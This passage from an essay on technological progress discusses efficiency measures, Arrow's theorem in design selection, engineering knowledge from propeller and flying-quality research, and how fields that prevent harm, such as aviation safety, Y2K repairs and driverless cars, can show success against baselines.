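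Lawler and Silenzi, in *Repensar la eficiencia*, accept Quintanilla's measure but argue that a good fit between goals and results is only part of a design's value. Their example is the coffee maker, which people may value for the experience of making coffee with it and the attention it demands, as well as for how well it works. They would also ask how an object distributes effort and skill among its users. Quintanilla could answer that anyone who enjoys making coffee slowly should add slowness to the list of goals. But another user would count it as a side effect, so the same coffee maker would have two values of E.

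### Attempting something new

A field could bring its technical efficiency arbitrarily close to 1 by attempting only easy things. Quintanilla therefore adds a second dimension of technological progress, innovation, which means extending control to new kinds of things. The first aeroplanes flew short distances and often crashed, so their technical efficiency was poor, but they gave people control over something they had not controlled before. Quintanilla suggests measuring innovation by the distance between how things are and how the designers intend them to be.

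Quintanilla draws a parallel with truthlikeness. A theory can be true but say very little, so measures of truthlikeness usually reward content as well as truth. Similarly, a technology can do exactly what its makers intend but achieve very little. Quintanilla proposes to combine innovation and efficiency in one function, but he does not give the function. Until someone does, we cannot say in general whether a field progressed more by building the first unreliable aeroplane or by making an existing balloon a little safer. He also accepts that a theory of technological progress cannot avoid questions of value, because choosing the goals is part of defining a technical system.

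### Adding up the scores

Designs often meet their goals to varying degrees. The main purpose of a greenhouse is to trap heat from the sun, but *How Designers Think* notes that gardeners may also care about its cost, lifespan, ease of assembly and appearance. Engineers often score each design on each criterion in a table and add up the scores.

*Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) shows how the result can depend on the scale. In its example, a team choosing among three designs for a production process grades each design on equally weighted criteria, from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent).

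| Criterion | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Controllability | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Revenues | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum of grades** | **14** | **13** | **11** |

X wins. Suppose the team instead gives three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst. Y now wins with 9 points, against 8 for X and 7 for Z, although the designs have not changed.

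A better method of adding might seem to be the remedy. In 2005 the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that no general method will do everything an engineer would reasonably ask of it. He noticed that combining criteria is like combining votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Each criterion ranks the designs, much as a voter ranks candidates, and the engineer needs one overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Jacobs and colleagues restate the conditions for designs:

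- **Unrestricted scope.** The method works whatever the designs' performances are, and it always produces a complete and consistent ranking. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.
- **Weak Pareto principle.** If one design is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant concepts.** The ranking of two designs depends only on how those two perform, and not on any other design.
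- **Non-dominance.** No single criterion determines the overall ranking whatever the others show.

If there are at least three designs and a finite number of criteria, no method satisfies all four conditions. The theorem assumes that each criterion only ranks the designs, and that gains on different criteria can't be compared.

Some simple methods show where the conditions conflict. Adding up rank points violates independence. In the example above, Y beats Z by 9 points to 7. If the team withdraws X and ranks the other two again, Y is better on yield and controllability and Z on safety and revenues, so they tie at 6 points each. Y's lead over Z therefore depended on including X. Ranking by safety alone satisfies independence but violates non-dominance.

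Another method is to compare designs two at a time and prefer the one that is better on more criteria. It satisfies independence and seems a natural way to judge progress, but it can produce a cycle, in which each new model beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Here are four successive models of a car, with scores out of ten.

| Model | Speed | Comfort | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
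| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Each model beats the one before it on two of the three criteria, yet model 4 is worse than model 1 on all three. A company could truthfully advertise every new model as better than the last in most respects and end up with a worse car than it started with. Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two designs, but a field's record usually contains many more.

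The theorem rules out a method that always works, but it still allows a sound choice in particular cases, such as when one design is best on every criterion. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that in most problems with several criteria nobody can rigorously define the "optimal" design. It takes this as a reason for philosophers to do more work on approximate forms of reasoning, which may not have a general theory, rather than as evidence that engineering is merely an art.

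### What more would one need to know?

Measuring each criterion more precisely usually does not remove the impossibility. Even if engineers know how much designs differ on each criterion, and not only how they rank, the impossibility remains as long as they cannot compare a difference in safety with a difference in cost. Jacobs and colleagues report that it also remains for ratio scales, such as weight in kilograms, on which it makes sense to say that one design is twice as heavy as another.

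Ratio scales without negative values are an exception. Someone could rank electric cars by multiplying top speed by range. Changing kilometres to miles multiplies every car's result by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that ratio scales are available when engineers choose among early concepts, because the scores are then mostly judgements about designs that nobody has built. The doubt is less serious when judging a field's past products, whose speed and range people can measure. But anyone who multiplies the two is still choosing to treat a doubling of speed as worth the same as a doubling of range.

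The team can avoid the theorem and use a consistent method if grades can be compared across criteria. If a grade of 2 for safety is as bad as a grade of 2 for revenues, the team can choose the design whose worst grade is highest. X and Y both have a 1, and Z's worst grade is 2, so Z wins. If instead a one-step gain is worth the same on every criterion, the team can add up the grades, and X wins. The team must still decide which comparisons are sound.

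Engineers disagree about how often they have this information. Scott and Antonsson (1999) argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design and that its conditions are unreasonable for engineering criteria. Franssen replied that the two problems have the same structure and that the conditions are reasonable if interpreted correctly. Franssen seems right about the logic, but an engineer often knows more than a ballot paper can record. If a client has said, for example, that cutting a day from construction is worth £10,000, the engineer can compare time with money, and Arrow's assumptions no longer hold.

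Jacobs and colleagues think the criteria in a real design would very rarely all be comparable. One reason is that trade-offs often have limits, as when no saving in cost makes up for a bridge too weak to stand. Another is that some people refuse to trade certain moral values, such as safety, against anything else. Putting all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 does not help, because whoever chooses the scale decides how much a gain on one criterion is worth in terms of another. Stuart Pugh, who devised a widely used table for comparing designs, told engineers to use its scores as a guide to discussion and not to add them up.

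### Comparison without weights

If one design is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it is better overall, however the criteria are weighted. Suppose washing machines A and B meet the same four goals and shake the floor equally, but A also fades colours, shrinks wool and leaks. B is then the better design, because it has all of A's advantages and three fewer faults.

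This verdict does not depend on how finely anyone describes the faults, because a critic who lists the shaking as four effects has to list all four for both machines. The values of F and E alone would not have been enough to support the verdict, though. If B's one side effect had been a tendency to catch fire, its technical efficiency would still be 0.67, but B would no longer be at least as good as A in every respect.

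The same test cannot rank B against C, because C finishes within an hour and B does not, but C has five faults that B lacks. Ruling out A can still be useful, since a buyer with any set of weights then needs to compare only B and C.

Such clear cases become rarer as the list of criteria grows. Suppose that two unrelated designs never tie, and that each has an even chance of being better on any criterion, independently of the others. The chance that one of them is better on all *n* criteria is then

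2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 1 in 8 for four criteria and 1 in 512 for ten. Successive versions of a product are not unrelated, however. An engineer who repairs a faulty door latch and leaves the rest of the aircraft alone has a good chance of making it better in one respect and worse in none. This kind of progress is the easiest to establish, provided that the repair has no effect that is missing from the list. A heavier latch, for example, would also use slightly more fuel.

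### When people weigh side effects differently

In the last chapter of his 1984 book *Is Science Progressive?*, Niiniluoto wrote that progress in tractors, locomotives or computers has an unambiguous meaning once people have agreed on the criteria and their weights. But if two groups disagree about the weights, for example about how much environmental damage matters, their evaluations become "incommensurable", he wrote in a passage that Quintanilla quotes. He compared such groups to scientists in rival Kuhnian paradigms.

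Disagreements over designs are usually shallower than those between rival scientific paradigms, whose members may not even share a vocabulary for describing what they see. A farmer and an environmentalist can agree on how much a tractor pulls and how much fuel it burns, and disagree only about which matters more. Niiniluoto himself now insists on separating an artefact's objective properties from the values by which people assess it. Some sociologists deny this distinction and say that machines work because the relevant social groups have chosen them. He replies that this is true of fetishes, whose powers exist only in the minds of believers, but not of real tools such as a car, whose top speed does not depend on who chose it.

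He does not expect everyone to settle on the same values. He proposes seven headings for assessing a technology: effectiveness, economic profit, beauty, the health of users, the health of the natural environment, ethics and social impact. He acknowledges there is no consensus on the best framework. He wants citizens to discuss the values publicly, and he objects both to an elite imposing its own values and to the idea that the choice is arbitrary.

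A vote would not necessarily settle the matter, because Arrow's theorem applies to people as well as to criteria. The engineer George Hazelrigg concluded in 1996 that the collective satisfaction of a group of customers does not exist. Others, such as Ralph Keeney, combine the preferences of a group by assuming that one person's gain can be compared with another's. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the two sides disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what information is available.

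People who disagree about weights may still reach the same verdict. If a one-grade difference means the same on every criterion, design X beats design Y for anyone who gives safety more than a fifth of the total weight, because X is four grades better on safety and one grade worse on each of the other three criteria. X also beats design Z for anyone who gives revenues less than two fifths. Someone who gives safety 30% of the weight and someone who gives it 60% will therefore both choose X, as long as both give revenues less than two fifths. It is worth calculating how far the weights can move before the winner changes, and only then arguing about them.

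Publishing a specification before the test also helps with part of the problem. The makers of washing machine A then cannot drop the one-hour goal after missing it. A specification can also turn a known side effect into a goal, for instance by limiting how much the machine may shake the floor. People with different values can then agree on whether a machine meets the specification. They may still disagree about whether meeting it is progress, because choosing the limits involved a judgement about what matters.

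A specification also does not protect against side effects that its writers did not foresee. An early specification for an insecticide might well have required it to keep killing mosquitoes for months after spraying. DDT would have met that requirement, but the persistence that kept it effective also let it build up in birds of prey.

Groups with different values can sometimes write a specification together without agreeing on how to weight their goals. Environmentalists could set the most water a washing machine may use, and householders could set the heaviest stain it must remove. Any machine that meets both limits is acceptable to both groups, though they may rank the acceptable machines differently. If no machine meets both, one group has to relax its limit, and they again have to argue about how much water to use for cleaner clothes.

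## What accumulates in such a field, and why do some advance faster?

Aircraft wear out or go out of date, but engineers can use what they learned from one aircraft to design the next. A practical field therefore accumulates knowledge as well as products. Much of this knowledge is not general theory, and it can grow for decades while the theory does not advance.

Walter Vincenti, an American aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, sorted what designers know into six kinds in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. The table lists them as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and adds examples.

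| Kind of knowledge | Example from aeronautics |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A fixed wing holds the aircraft up while an engine drives it forward |
| Criteria and specifications | A limit on how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick |
| Theoretical tools | Joukowski's theorem on lift |
| Quantitative data | Tables of propeller performance |
| Practical considerations | The pressure that riveters learned, by feel, to apply to an aluminium skin |
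| Design instrumentalities (ways of going about the work) | Dividing an aircraft into wing, fuselage and landing gear, and the design of each into smaller problems |

Of Vincenti's six kinds of knowledge, the tools and the data roughly match what Bunge called substantive theories. Vincenti thought the other four prescribe what to do, but they also include descriptive facts. For example, how a wing works is a fact, and it becomes advice only for someone who wants to fly.

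In *What Engineers Know*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001) argues that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. When scientists find a basic flaw in a theory, he says, they lose much of what they thought they knew, whereas a handbook of stress calculations works anywhere if engineers allow for the circumstances. That condition is hard to meet, as the Admiralty's switch from lemons to limes showed.

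### The Stanford propellers

During the First World War, aircraft designers needed to match propellers to engines and airframes, but they could not accurately calculate how a propeller would perform. The usual theory treated each blade as a row of small wings and added up the forces on them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Analysis of Propellers*, this method overstates efficiency by 5% to 10%, and some of its assumptions fail when the blade stalls.

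William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University decided to measure propellers systematically. Over the winter of 1916–17 they built a wind tunnel with a throat 5.5 feet across, for model propellers 3 feet in diameter. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, reported on the first 48 models. By 1926 the two men had tested 125, as Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, recounts. The propellers came in families that differed in the twist of the blades and other features of their shape. In each run, the experimenters held the wind speed roughly constant, varied the speed of rotation, and measured the thrust and the torque (the turning force that the engine has to supply). From these they could work out the efficiency, which is the useful power divided by the power supplied:

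efficiency = (thrust × *V*) / (2π × *n* × torque),

where *V* is the speed of the air and *n* the number of turns per second.

To apply the results to full-sized propellers, they used a similarity rule. For a given shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio *V*/(*nD*), where *D* is the diameter. Suppose an aircraft flies at 120 miles per hour, or 176 feet per second, with a nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second. The ratio is 176/(20 × 9), or 0.98. A three-foot model turning at the same rate in a 40-mile-per-hour wind has the same ratio, so it should have the same efficiency. One run on a small model could therefore cover many combinations of size and speed.

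The rule is only approximate, because some effects, such as air friction, do not scale in this way. Durand and Lesley, in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, checked it by flying five full-sized propellers and comparing them with models of the same shape. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6% to 10% higher in flight than predicted from the models.

The result was a catalogue that aircraft designers used for many years. Durand and Lesley did not need a theory that could predict a propeller's performance from its shape to produce it. They did need some theory, because they used the similarity rule to scale their results and needed some idea of which features were worth varying.

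Their data then helped to improve the theory. Weick (1926) describes in *Propeller design I* how the US Navy continued to treat blades as rows of small wings, but took the properties of those wings from tests on model propellers instead of model wings. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the same measurements to examine the accepted explanation of how propellers work. Designers could use the measurements before the explanation came.

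### What do pilots want?

Unlike Durand and Lesley, engineers who wanted to make aircraft pleasant and safe to fly did not know what to measure. Pilots could tell a good aeroplane from a bad one, but designers could not base calculations on a word like "responsive".

Early designers did not know how stable an aeroplane should be. A stable aeroplane returns to steady flight by itself after a gust, but for the same reason it resists a pilot who wants to turn. According to Harper and Cooper's *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* (1984), the Wright brothers kept a balance between stability and control, and altered their machine as they attempted longer flights. Vincenti's 1988 article in *Invention & Technology* is about how it came to seem obvious that an aeroplane should be inherently stable.

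American engineers took about 25 years, from 1918 to 1943, to turn pilots' wishes into specifications. They had to find quantities that pilots cared about and instruments could record, and develop both the instruments and flying techniques that gave repeatable results. Meanwhile, pilots became clearer about what they liked. Finally, the engineers measured many aircraft and compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions.

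Edward Warner, a consultant to the Douglas company on its DC-4 airliner, made the first American attempt at a full set of requirements for flying qualities. He asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, to test them in flight. Hartley Soulé ran the study and found that several requirements needed revision. Robert Gilruth then led a larger programme with Melvin Gough. *Journey in Aeronautical Research* records that Gilruth's requirements drew on tests of 16 aeroplanes. He set them out in 1943 in *Requirements for satisfactory flying qualities of airplanes*.

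This work produced a measure called stick force per g. Pilots pulling out of a dive at 4 g feel four times their normal weight. Stick force per g is how much harder they must pull on the stick for each additional g. If it is too low, a pilot can overload the wings by accident, and if it is too high, a tight turn becomes exhausting. With a limit of six pounds per g, for example, a 4 g pull-out takes at most 18 pounds of force, because 4 g is 3 g more than the 1 g of level flight.

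A new specification is progress even though it improves no existing aeroplane, because designers can then calculate whether a new aircraft is likely to satisfy its pilots, and test pilots can check whether it meets the limits. Laudan complained of goals that people could not recognise if they achieved them. The engineers who worked on flying qualities started with such a goal and made much of it recognisable. This kind of work is a normal part of engineering. Vincenti, whom Pitt quotes, says the first level of design is to translate a "usually ill-defined" requirement into a concrete technical problem. Customers cannot do this themselves, because they tend to think of only one or two features and cannot say what else those features require.

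A specification can also be precise and wrong, as Soulé's tests showed. If pilots disliked the aircraft that met a limit as often as those that broke it, the limit would be useless, however exactly engineers could measure it. To show that a specification is progress, engineers need evidence that it agrees with the original aim, preferably from aircraft they did not use to write it. They also have to keep checking, because pilots take on new tasks and aircraft change. The US military was still issuing flying-quality specifications in 1969, along with a separate *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785B(ASG)* (1969).

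### Can a rule for action be true?

Engineers write down much of what they know as advice of the form "if you want X in situation S, do Y". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called such statements technical norms. In *On Norms In General*, from his Gifford Lectures, he gives the example "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it". This norm presupposes that the hut will not be habitable unless it is heated, which is true or false whether or not anyone wants to live there. But von Wright thought the norm itself neither describes anything nor gives an order, and he was unsure how it relates to truth.

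Niiniluoto was more confident, and argued in 1993 that technical norms make up a "design science" and that the norm about the hut is true exactly when heating really is necessary to make the hut habitable. He did not explain why, so Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018) tried to do so in *Practical Inference*, using a logic of actions. Roughly, "if you want X in situation S, do Y" is true if every course of action that leads from S to X includes Y.

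This suits the hut, but engineers usually have several ways to reach a goal. Zwart and colleagues admit that hardly any design problem has a step that all its solutions share, and that a realistic norm would be only that one should *normally* do Y. In 1935, an engineer might have advised that anyone who wants to build an airliner should give it propellers. If this norm is about every possible method, it was already false, because jet airliners were possible before anyone had built one. If it is about the methods engineers had at the time, it was true and later became false. The first reading belongs to what Zwart and colleagues call technical realism, the view that what is technically possible never changes.

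On the second reading, an invention can make an old norm false even though nobody has lost any knowledge. That makes "you must do Y" a poor unit for measuring progress. Niiniluoto also allowed weaker norms, in which Y is enough to bring about X or makes it likely. Propellers can still get an airliner into the air, even though jet engines now exist. To judge a field's record, it is more useful to ask how many reliable means it has found and in what conditions each one works. Someone who agrees with von Wright that norms are neither true nor false can ask the same questions, because each norm rests on a causal claim that is true or false and that engineers can test.

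### Why general laws are not enough

A tank of water with a hole in its side shows how far a practical field can get with statements that nobody can derive from a theory. If there were no friction and the jet stayed as wide as the hole, the water would flow out at a rate of *A*√(2*gh*), where *A* is the area of the hole, *h* the depth of the water above it and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Real tanks empty more slowly, so engineers write

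*Q* = *C* × *A* × √(2*gh*)

and find the coefficient *C* by experiment. For a hole with sharp edges it is about 0.6. If the hole has an area of 10 square centimetres and lies 1.25 metres below the surface, the simple theory predicts about 5 litres per second, but only about 3 come out.

Problems like this one helped to split the study of moving fluids into hydrodynamics, a mathematical theory, and hydraulics, a practical subject full of measured coefficients. The Austrian engineer Philipp Forchheimer defended hydraulics by pointing out that practical need forces tasks on engineers, so a solution that is unsatisfactory in theory but useful within limits is better than none.

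Tomar (2026), in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, uses this history to define how engineering theories differ from those of natural science. Suppose a theory of fluids explains three laws found by observation. Engineers then add two more laws, whose coefficients can be measured but correspond to nothing in the theory. The five laws together describe more of the world than the theory alone, so they are more useful, but nothing explains the two additions. Tomar concludes that engineering gains its usefulness "at the direct expense of theoretical unity".

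The loss is smaller than this suggests. The theory still explains the same three laws, and engineers now have two more. The share of laws that the theory explains has fallen from three out of three to three out of five. Anyone who judged hydraulics by its unity would call this a decline, but for someone building a canal it is plainly progress. Oddly, under this definition the two extra laws would no longer count as distinctively engineering laws if a physicist derived them, although engineers would use them exactly as before. Tomar accepts that the difference is one of degree. In the study of electric circuits, for example, theory and practice fit together closely.

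Even a correct general law seldom describes a device directly. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids include friction, but at the start of the twentieth century nobody could solve them for the flow around a whole wing. The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl made the problem manageable by dividing the flow into regions. Friction matters a great deal in a thin layer next to the surface, which he called the boundary layer, but engineers can mostly ignore it farther out. They can then use a different simplified description for each region and measure what is still missing. But they must first know which mechanism dominates in each part of the device, and they cannot learn this from the general equations.

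### Why do fields built around devices move fast?

Durand and Lesley could test a propeller, change the shape of its blades and test again. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, argues that being able to do this is the main reason some fields advance faster than others. Researchers learn from their errors, so a field's speed depends on how good its tests are and how many it can run. The results need to be true, stable when minor conditions change, and detailed enough to show what went wrong. The tests need to be quick, cheap and easy for many teams to run at once. Strength on one of these six conditions can only partly make up for weakness on another.

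Fields differ widely on these conditions. A programmer may see within seconds whether a change works. Chemists often wait hours or days, doctors running a trial may wait years, and some experiments in particle physics take decades from planning to results. Economists have no small test economies to experiment on.

According to Spescha, working on a device brings four further advantages. The first is that many of the background assumptions every experiment relies on, such as those about its instruments, are built into the device. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of a bolt may find out when it breaks, whereas an economist who chooses the wrong statistical model gets no such warning because the computer still prints a neat result.

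Second, a working device can end an argument. People could dispute for years whether a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person, but not after they had seen one do it.

Thirdly, success is more informative than failure. When a device fails, any of its parts or assumptions may be to blame. But Spescha argues that when it works, its makers have evidence that the theory behind it and all their assumptions are at least roughly true.

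Finally, the parts of a device have to fit together, so the people who make them have to coordinate. Researchers who study the same question with different data and methods have no such constraint, and their findings often conflict.

The third advantage is the most doubtful. Lemon juice prevented scurvy, but the theory that it did so because it was acidic was false. Spescha answers that an adequate theory will emerge if people vary the technology enough. If the Navy had tried the juice of several fruits on equally long voyages, it would have had a good chance of discovering its mistake. A device that works in one form is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it, but the evidence becomes much better if the device keeps working as its makers change it.

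Spescha supports the whole account only with comparisons between fields, and doesn't measure how fast each has progressed. Computing, robotics and artificial intelligence, which Spescha counts among the fastest, are also young and well funded. Spescha argues that money cannot be the whole explanation, because many important questions remain open even though answering them could bring large profits or great prestige. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in speed is due to testing.

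The early history of flight partly supports the account. Around 1900, French builders did little analysis and tested whole machines in the air. The Wright brothers first tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, and they succeeded in flying years earlier. Testing models was quicker, cheaper and safer than testing aeroplanes. But the Wrights also did more theoretical work, so they chose better designs to test as well as testing them faster.

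Spescha defines progress as theories getting closer to the truth, but expects large differences between fields to show up under other definitions too. That may not always be true. Engineers kept learning how to manage turbulent flow in pipes and channels while theorists made little headway in explaining it, so hydraulics progressed faster by Douglas's standard of practical power than by Spescha's.

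### When the device gives no signal

All this assumes that a device's faults will show up, but some are too rare to appear in testing. A door latch that fails once in 100,000 flights will very probably pass a thousand test flights, and a worse latch might too.

Other faults take time to appear. Two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up in the air in early 1954. Both had worked in ordinary use, one for about 1,300 flights and the other for about 900. Pressurising the cabin on each flight had stretched it slightly, and the metal had gradually cracked.

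Faults can also stay hidden because nobody is using the failed part. A seized backup pump goes unnoticed until the main pump stops.

In such cases "it works" is no longer strong evidence, and two of Spescha's advantages are much weaker. There is no clear signal to settle arguments, and success supports the designers' assumptions only for the conditions in which the device has operated so far. Spescha says the verdict on a prototype depends on the test conditions, and recommends a worst case, a best case or a broadly representative one. But engineers can set up the worst case only if they know what makes conditions bad for the device. Before 1954 the Comet's designers had tested its cabin at much more than its normal pressure, but they had underestimated how quickly repeated flights would weaken it.

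If Spescha is right about feedback, a field can progress faster on some problems than on others. Aircraft makers learn from every flight how fast an aeroplane goes and how much fuel it burns, so they should improve speed and fuel use quickly. They learn far less about faults that cause one crash in a million flights. Rapid progress in everyday performance is therefore poor evidence of equally rapid progress in preventing rare disasters.

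Engineers can sometimes create the missing signal. After the Comet crashes, investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it until it burst. This simulated years of flying in weeks. Holst and Frølich had done something similar for scurvy with their guinea pigs. A new test like this is an important advance for a practical field because it can speed up all the work that follows. But it depends on some understanding of the problem. The tank was a good substitute for flying only because pressure changes had cracked the metal.

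### Outside the tested range

The best case for deep theory concerns designs that go beyond anything engineers have tested. Suppose an aircraft flies at 240 miles per hour with a nine-foot propeller that turns 40 times a second. The ratio *V*/(*nD*) is 0.98, as it was for the slower aircraft and the model, so a designer using the similarity rule would expect the same efficiency. But the propeller's tips move at π × 9 × 40, or about 1,130 feet per second, slightly faster than sound at sea level. At that speed the air no longer flows smoothly around the tips, and the propeller loses much of its efficiency.

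Further tests on the same models in a wind of 40 miles per hour would not have revealed this problem, because the models' tips moved at only about 190 feet per second. A designer who understands how air compresses would know to compare tip speed with the speed of sound. Engineers therefore need some theory even to tell whether a new design lies within the tested range. The Admiralty had the same difficulty when it switched to limes.

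Theory can also mislead outside the tested range. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes a study he directed at a NACA laboratory between 1946 and 1948, when engineers were just beginning to explore supersonic flight. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had calculated that a triangular wing with a ridge along its thickest part would have much less drag if the ridge were farther forward. Vincenti's team built one wing with its ridge halfway back and another with its ridge only a fifth of the way back, and tested them at about one and a half times the speed of sound. The second wing had more drag than the first, although Puckett's theory predicted less.

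Puckett's theory left out friction, so the team suspected the boundary layer. Air in this layer can flow smoothly or become turbulent, and turbulent air causes much more friction. To see where the flow was turbulent, they adapted a British technique. They coated the wings with a mainly glycerin mixture, ran the tunnel until the turbulent areas had dried, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck to the areas that were still wet. The flow was smooth over about three quarters of the first wing but only a quarter of the second. The change in pressure meant to reduce the drag had also made more of the flow turbulent, and the extra friction outweighed the gain.

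The team needed a test to discover that the prediction was wrong, and a different piece of theory to work out why. That is a good reason to have both, but it does not show that engineers must fully understand a new design before they build it. If a test is cheap and a failure harms nobody, they can test a little beyond the known range, see what happens and go further. They have to rely more on theory when they cannot safely test a design in the conditions it will meet, which is also where they have had the least chance to check the theory.

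## How can a field that prevents harm show that it has succeeded?

A field that prevents harm succeeds when the harm does not happen. In the 1990s, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits, because it might treat the year 2000 as 1900. The work cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the experts had exaggerated the danger. Both groups would have expected few failures, so the outcome could not show which was right.

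To show that a field has prevented harm, people need to compare what happened with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the field's work. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, so they have to estimate it. With the Year 2000 bug, this was easy for a single program, because testers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and watch what it did. It was much harder to estimate what would have happened to a whole country if thousands of programs had failed in the same week.

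### Where baselines come from

The simplest baseline for a field that prevents harm is its own past record. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16, so the rate fell by more than a third. Comparisons between single years are much less informative. There were eight fatal accidents in 2025 and seven in 2024, a difference that chance could easily produce. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, but two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of the 2025 total. The rate for all accidents, fatal or not, was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, which was better than the 1.42 of 2024 but slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27.

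A trend is only meaningful if people count the same thing throughout. IATA counts damage to an aircraft as an accident if it costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower, and it has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005. Lighter damage now qualifies, so the record looks worse than it would if the threshold had risen with inflation. Even a consistent count doesn't show what caused a trend. Engines, weather forecasts and pilot training all changed over the same years, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to any one safety programme.

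A comparison group helps show whether prevention worked, because both groups experience the same outside changes. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But well-run airlines may be more likely to apply for the audit and pass it, so some of the difference may not be due to the audit.

The repairs for the year 2000 also had a comparison group: Italy, which did much less than the United States or Britain but still had few serious failures. This is some of the best evidence that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted. However, Italy relied less on old software, and it used many products that foreign suppliers had already repaired for all their customers. When a comparison group shares in the benefits of a measure, the measure looks less effective than it is.

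When places adopt a measure at different times, researchers can compare changes in harm instead of levels of harm. New York passed a law in 1984 requiring people in cars to wear seat belts, and most other American states followed over the next decade. Suppose road deaths fall by 15% in states that have just passed such a law and by 5% in states that have not yet done so. The 5% is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so researchers would attribute about ten percentage points of the fall to the law. Lasting differences between the states, such as worse roads, do not bias the result. But the method can mislead if states tend to pass laws after an unusually bad year, since deaths would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

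Sometimes a field has no untreated case to compare with. The world has only one ozone layer, and every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy ozone. Scientists therefore use models of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In one NASA simulation, production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year, and about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Scientists can check the chemistry in such a model by entering actual emissions and comparing the results with measurements, but they can't check the assumed 3% growth rate this way. Some countries might have cut back without a treaty, as the United States did when it banned most aerosols containing these chemicals in 1978.

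An estimate is most convincing when several baselines with different weaknesses agree. If nobody can find even one baseline, it may be impossible to refute the claim that a precaution is necessary. Critics have made this complaint about computer security.

### What does a clean record show?

Suppose engineers know how much harm to expect from an old system, and its replacement has caused none so far. A short clean record is weak evidence, as with the door latch that passes a thousand test flights, so the engineers need to know how long the record must be to count as strong evidence.

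Let *p* be the chance that the new system fails each time someone uses it, and assume that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were so large that a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time, engineers usually feel entitled to rule it out. The limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

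*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a door latch goes 1,000 flights without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below three per 1,000 flights. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000 flights, the engineer would need 300,000 flights without a failure, or about 470,000 if the latch fails once during the test.

"95% confidence" means that a latch that was not good enough would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the latch is good enough, because that also depends on what the engineer knew before the test. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the system stays the same. A thousand flights in warm weather don't show whether the latch works in ice, and if the latch is redesigned, the count of flights has to restart.

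In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could pass the same test for injuries in 3.9 million miles, or two months.

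Even good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and allowing for those makes the required distances much longer. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show it, or 11 billion for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such figures rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This has little effect on the 5 billion figure, because the cars would have about 43 deaths over that distance, but it has a large effect if the cars are much safer. For cars that are 80% safer, the same formula gives 78 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

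The baseline also changes over time. The US had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1994, and much of the later fall came from better vehicle design. A driverless car only as safe as the average car of 1994 would be less safe than the average car today.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before selling them. Ten years later, one company has driven almost 275 million miles, largely by running a taxi service.

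### What the driverless-car data can settle

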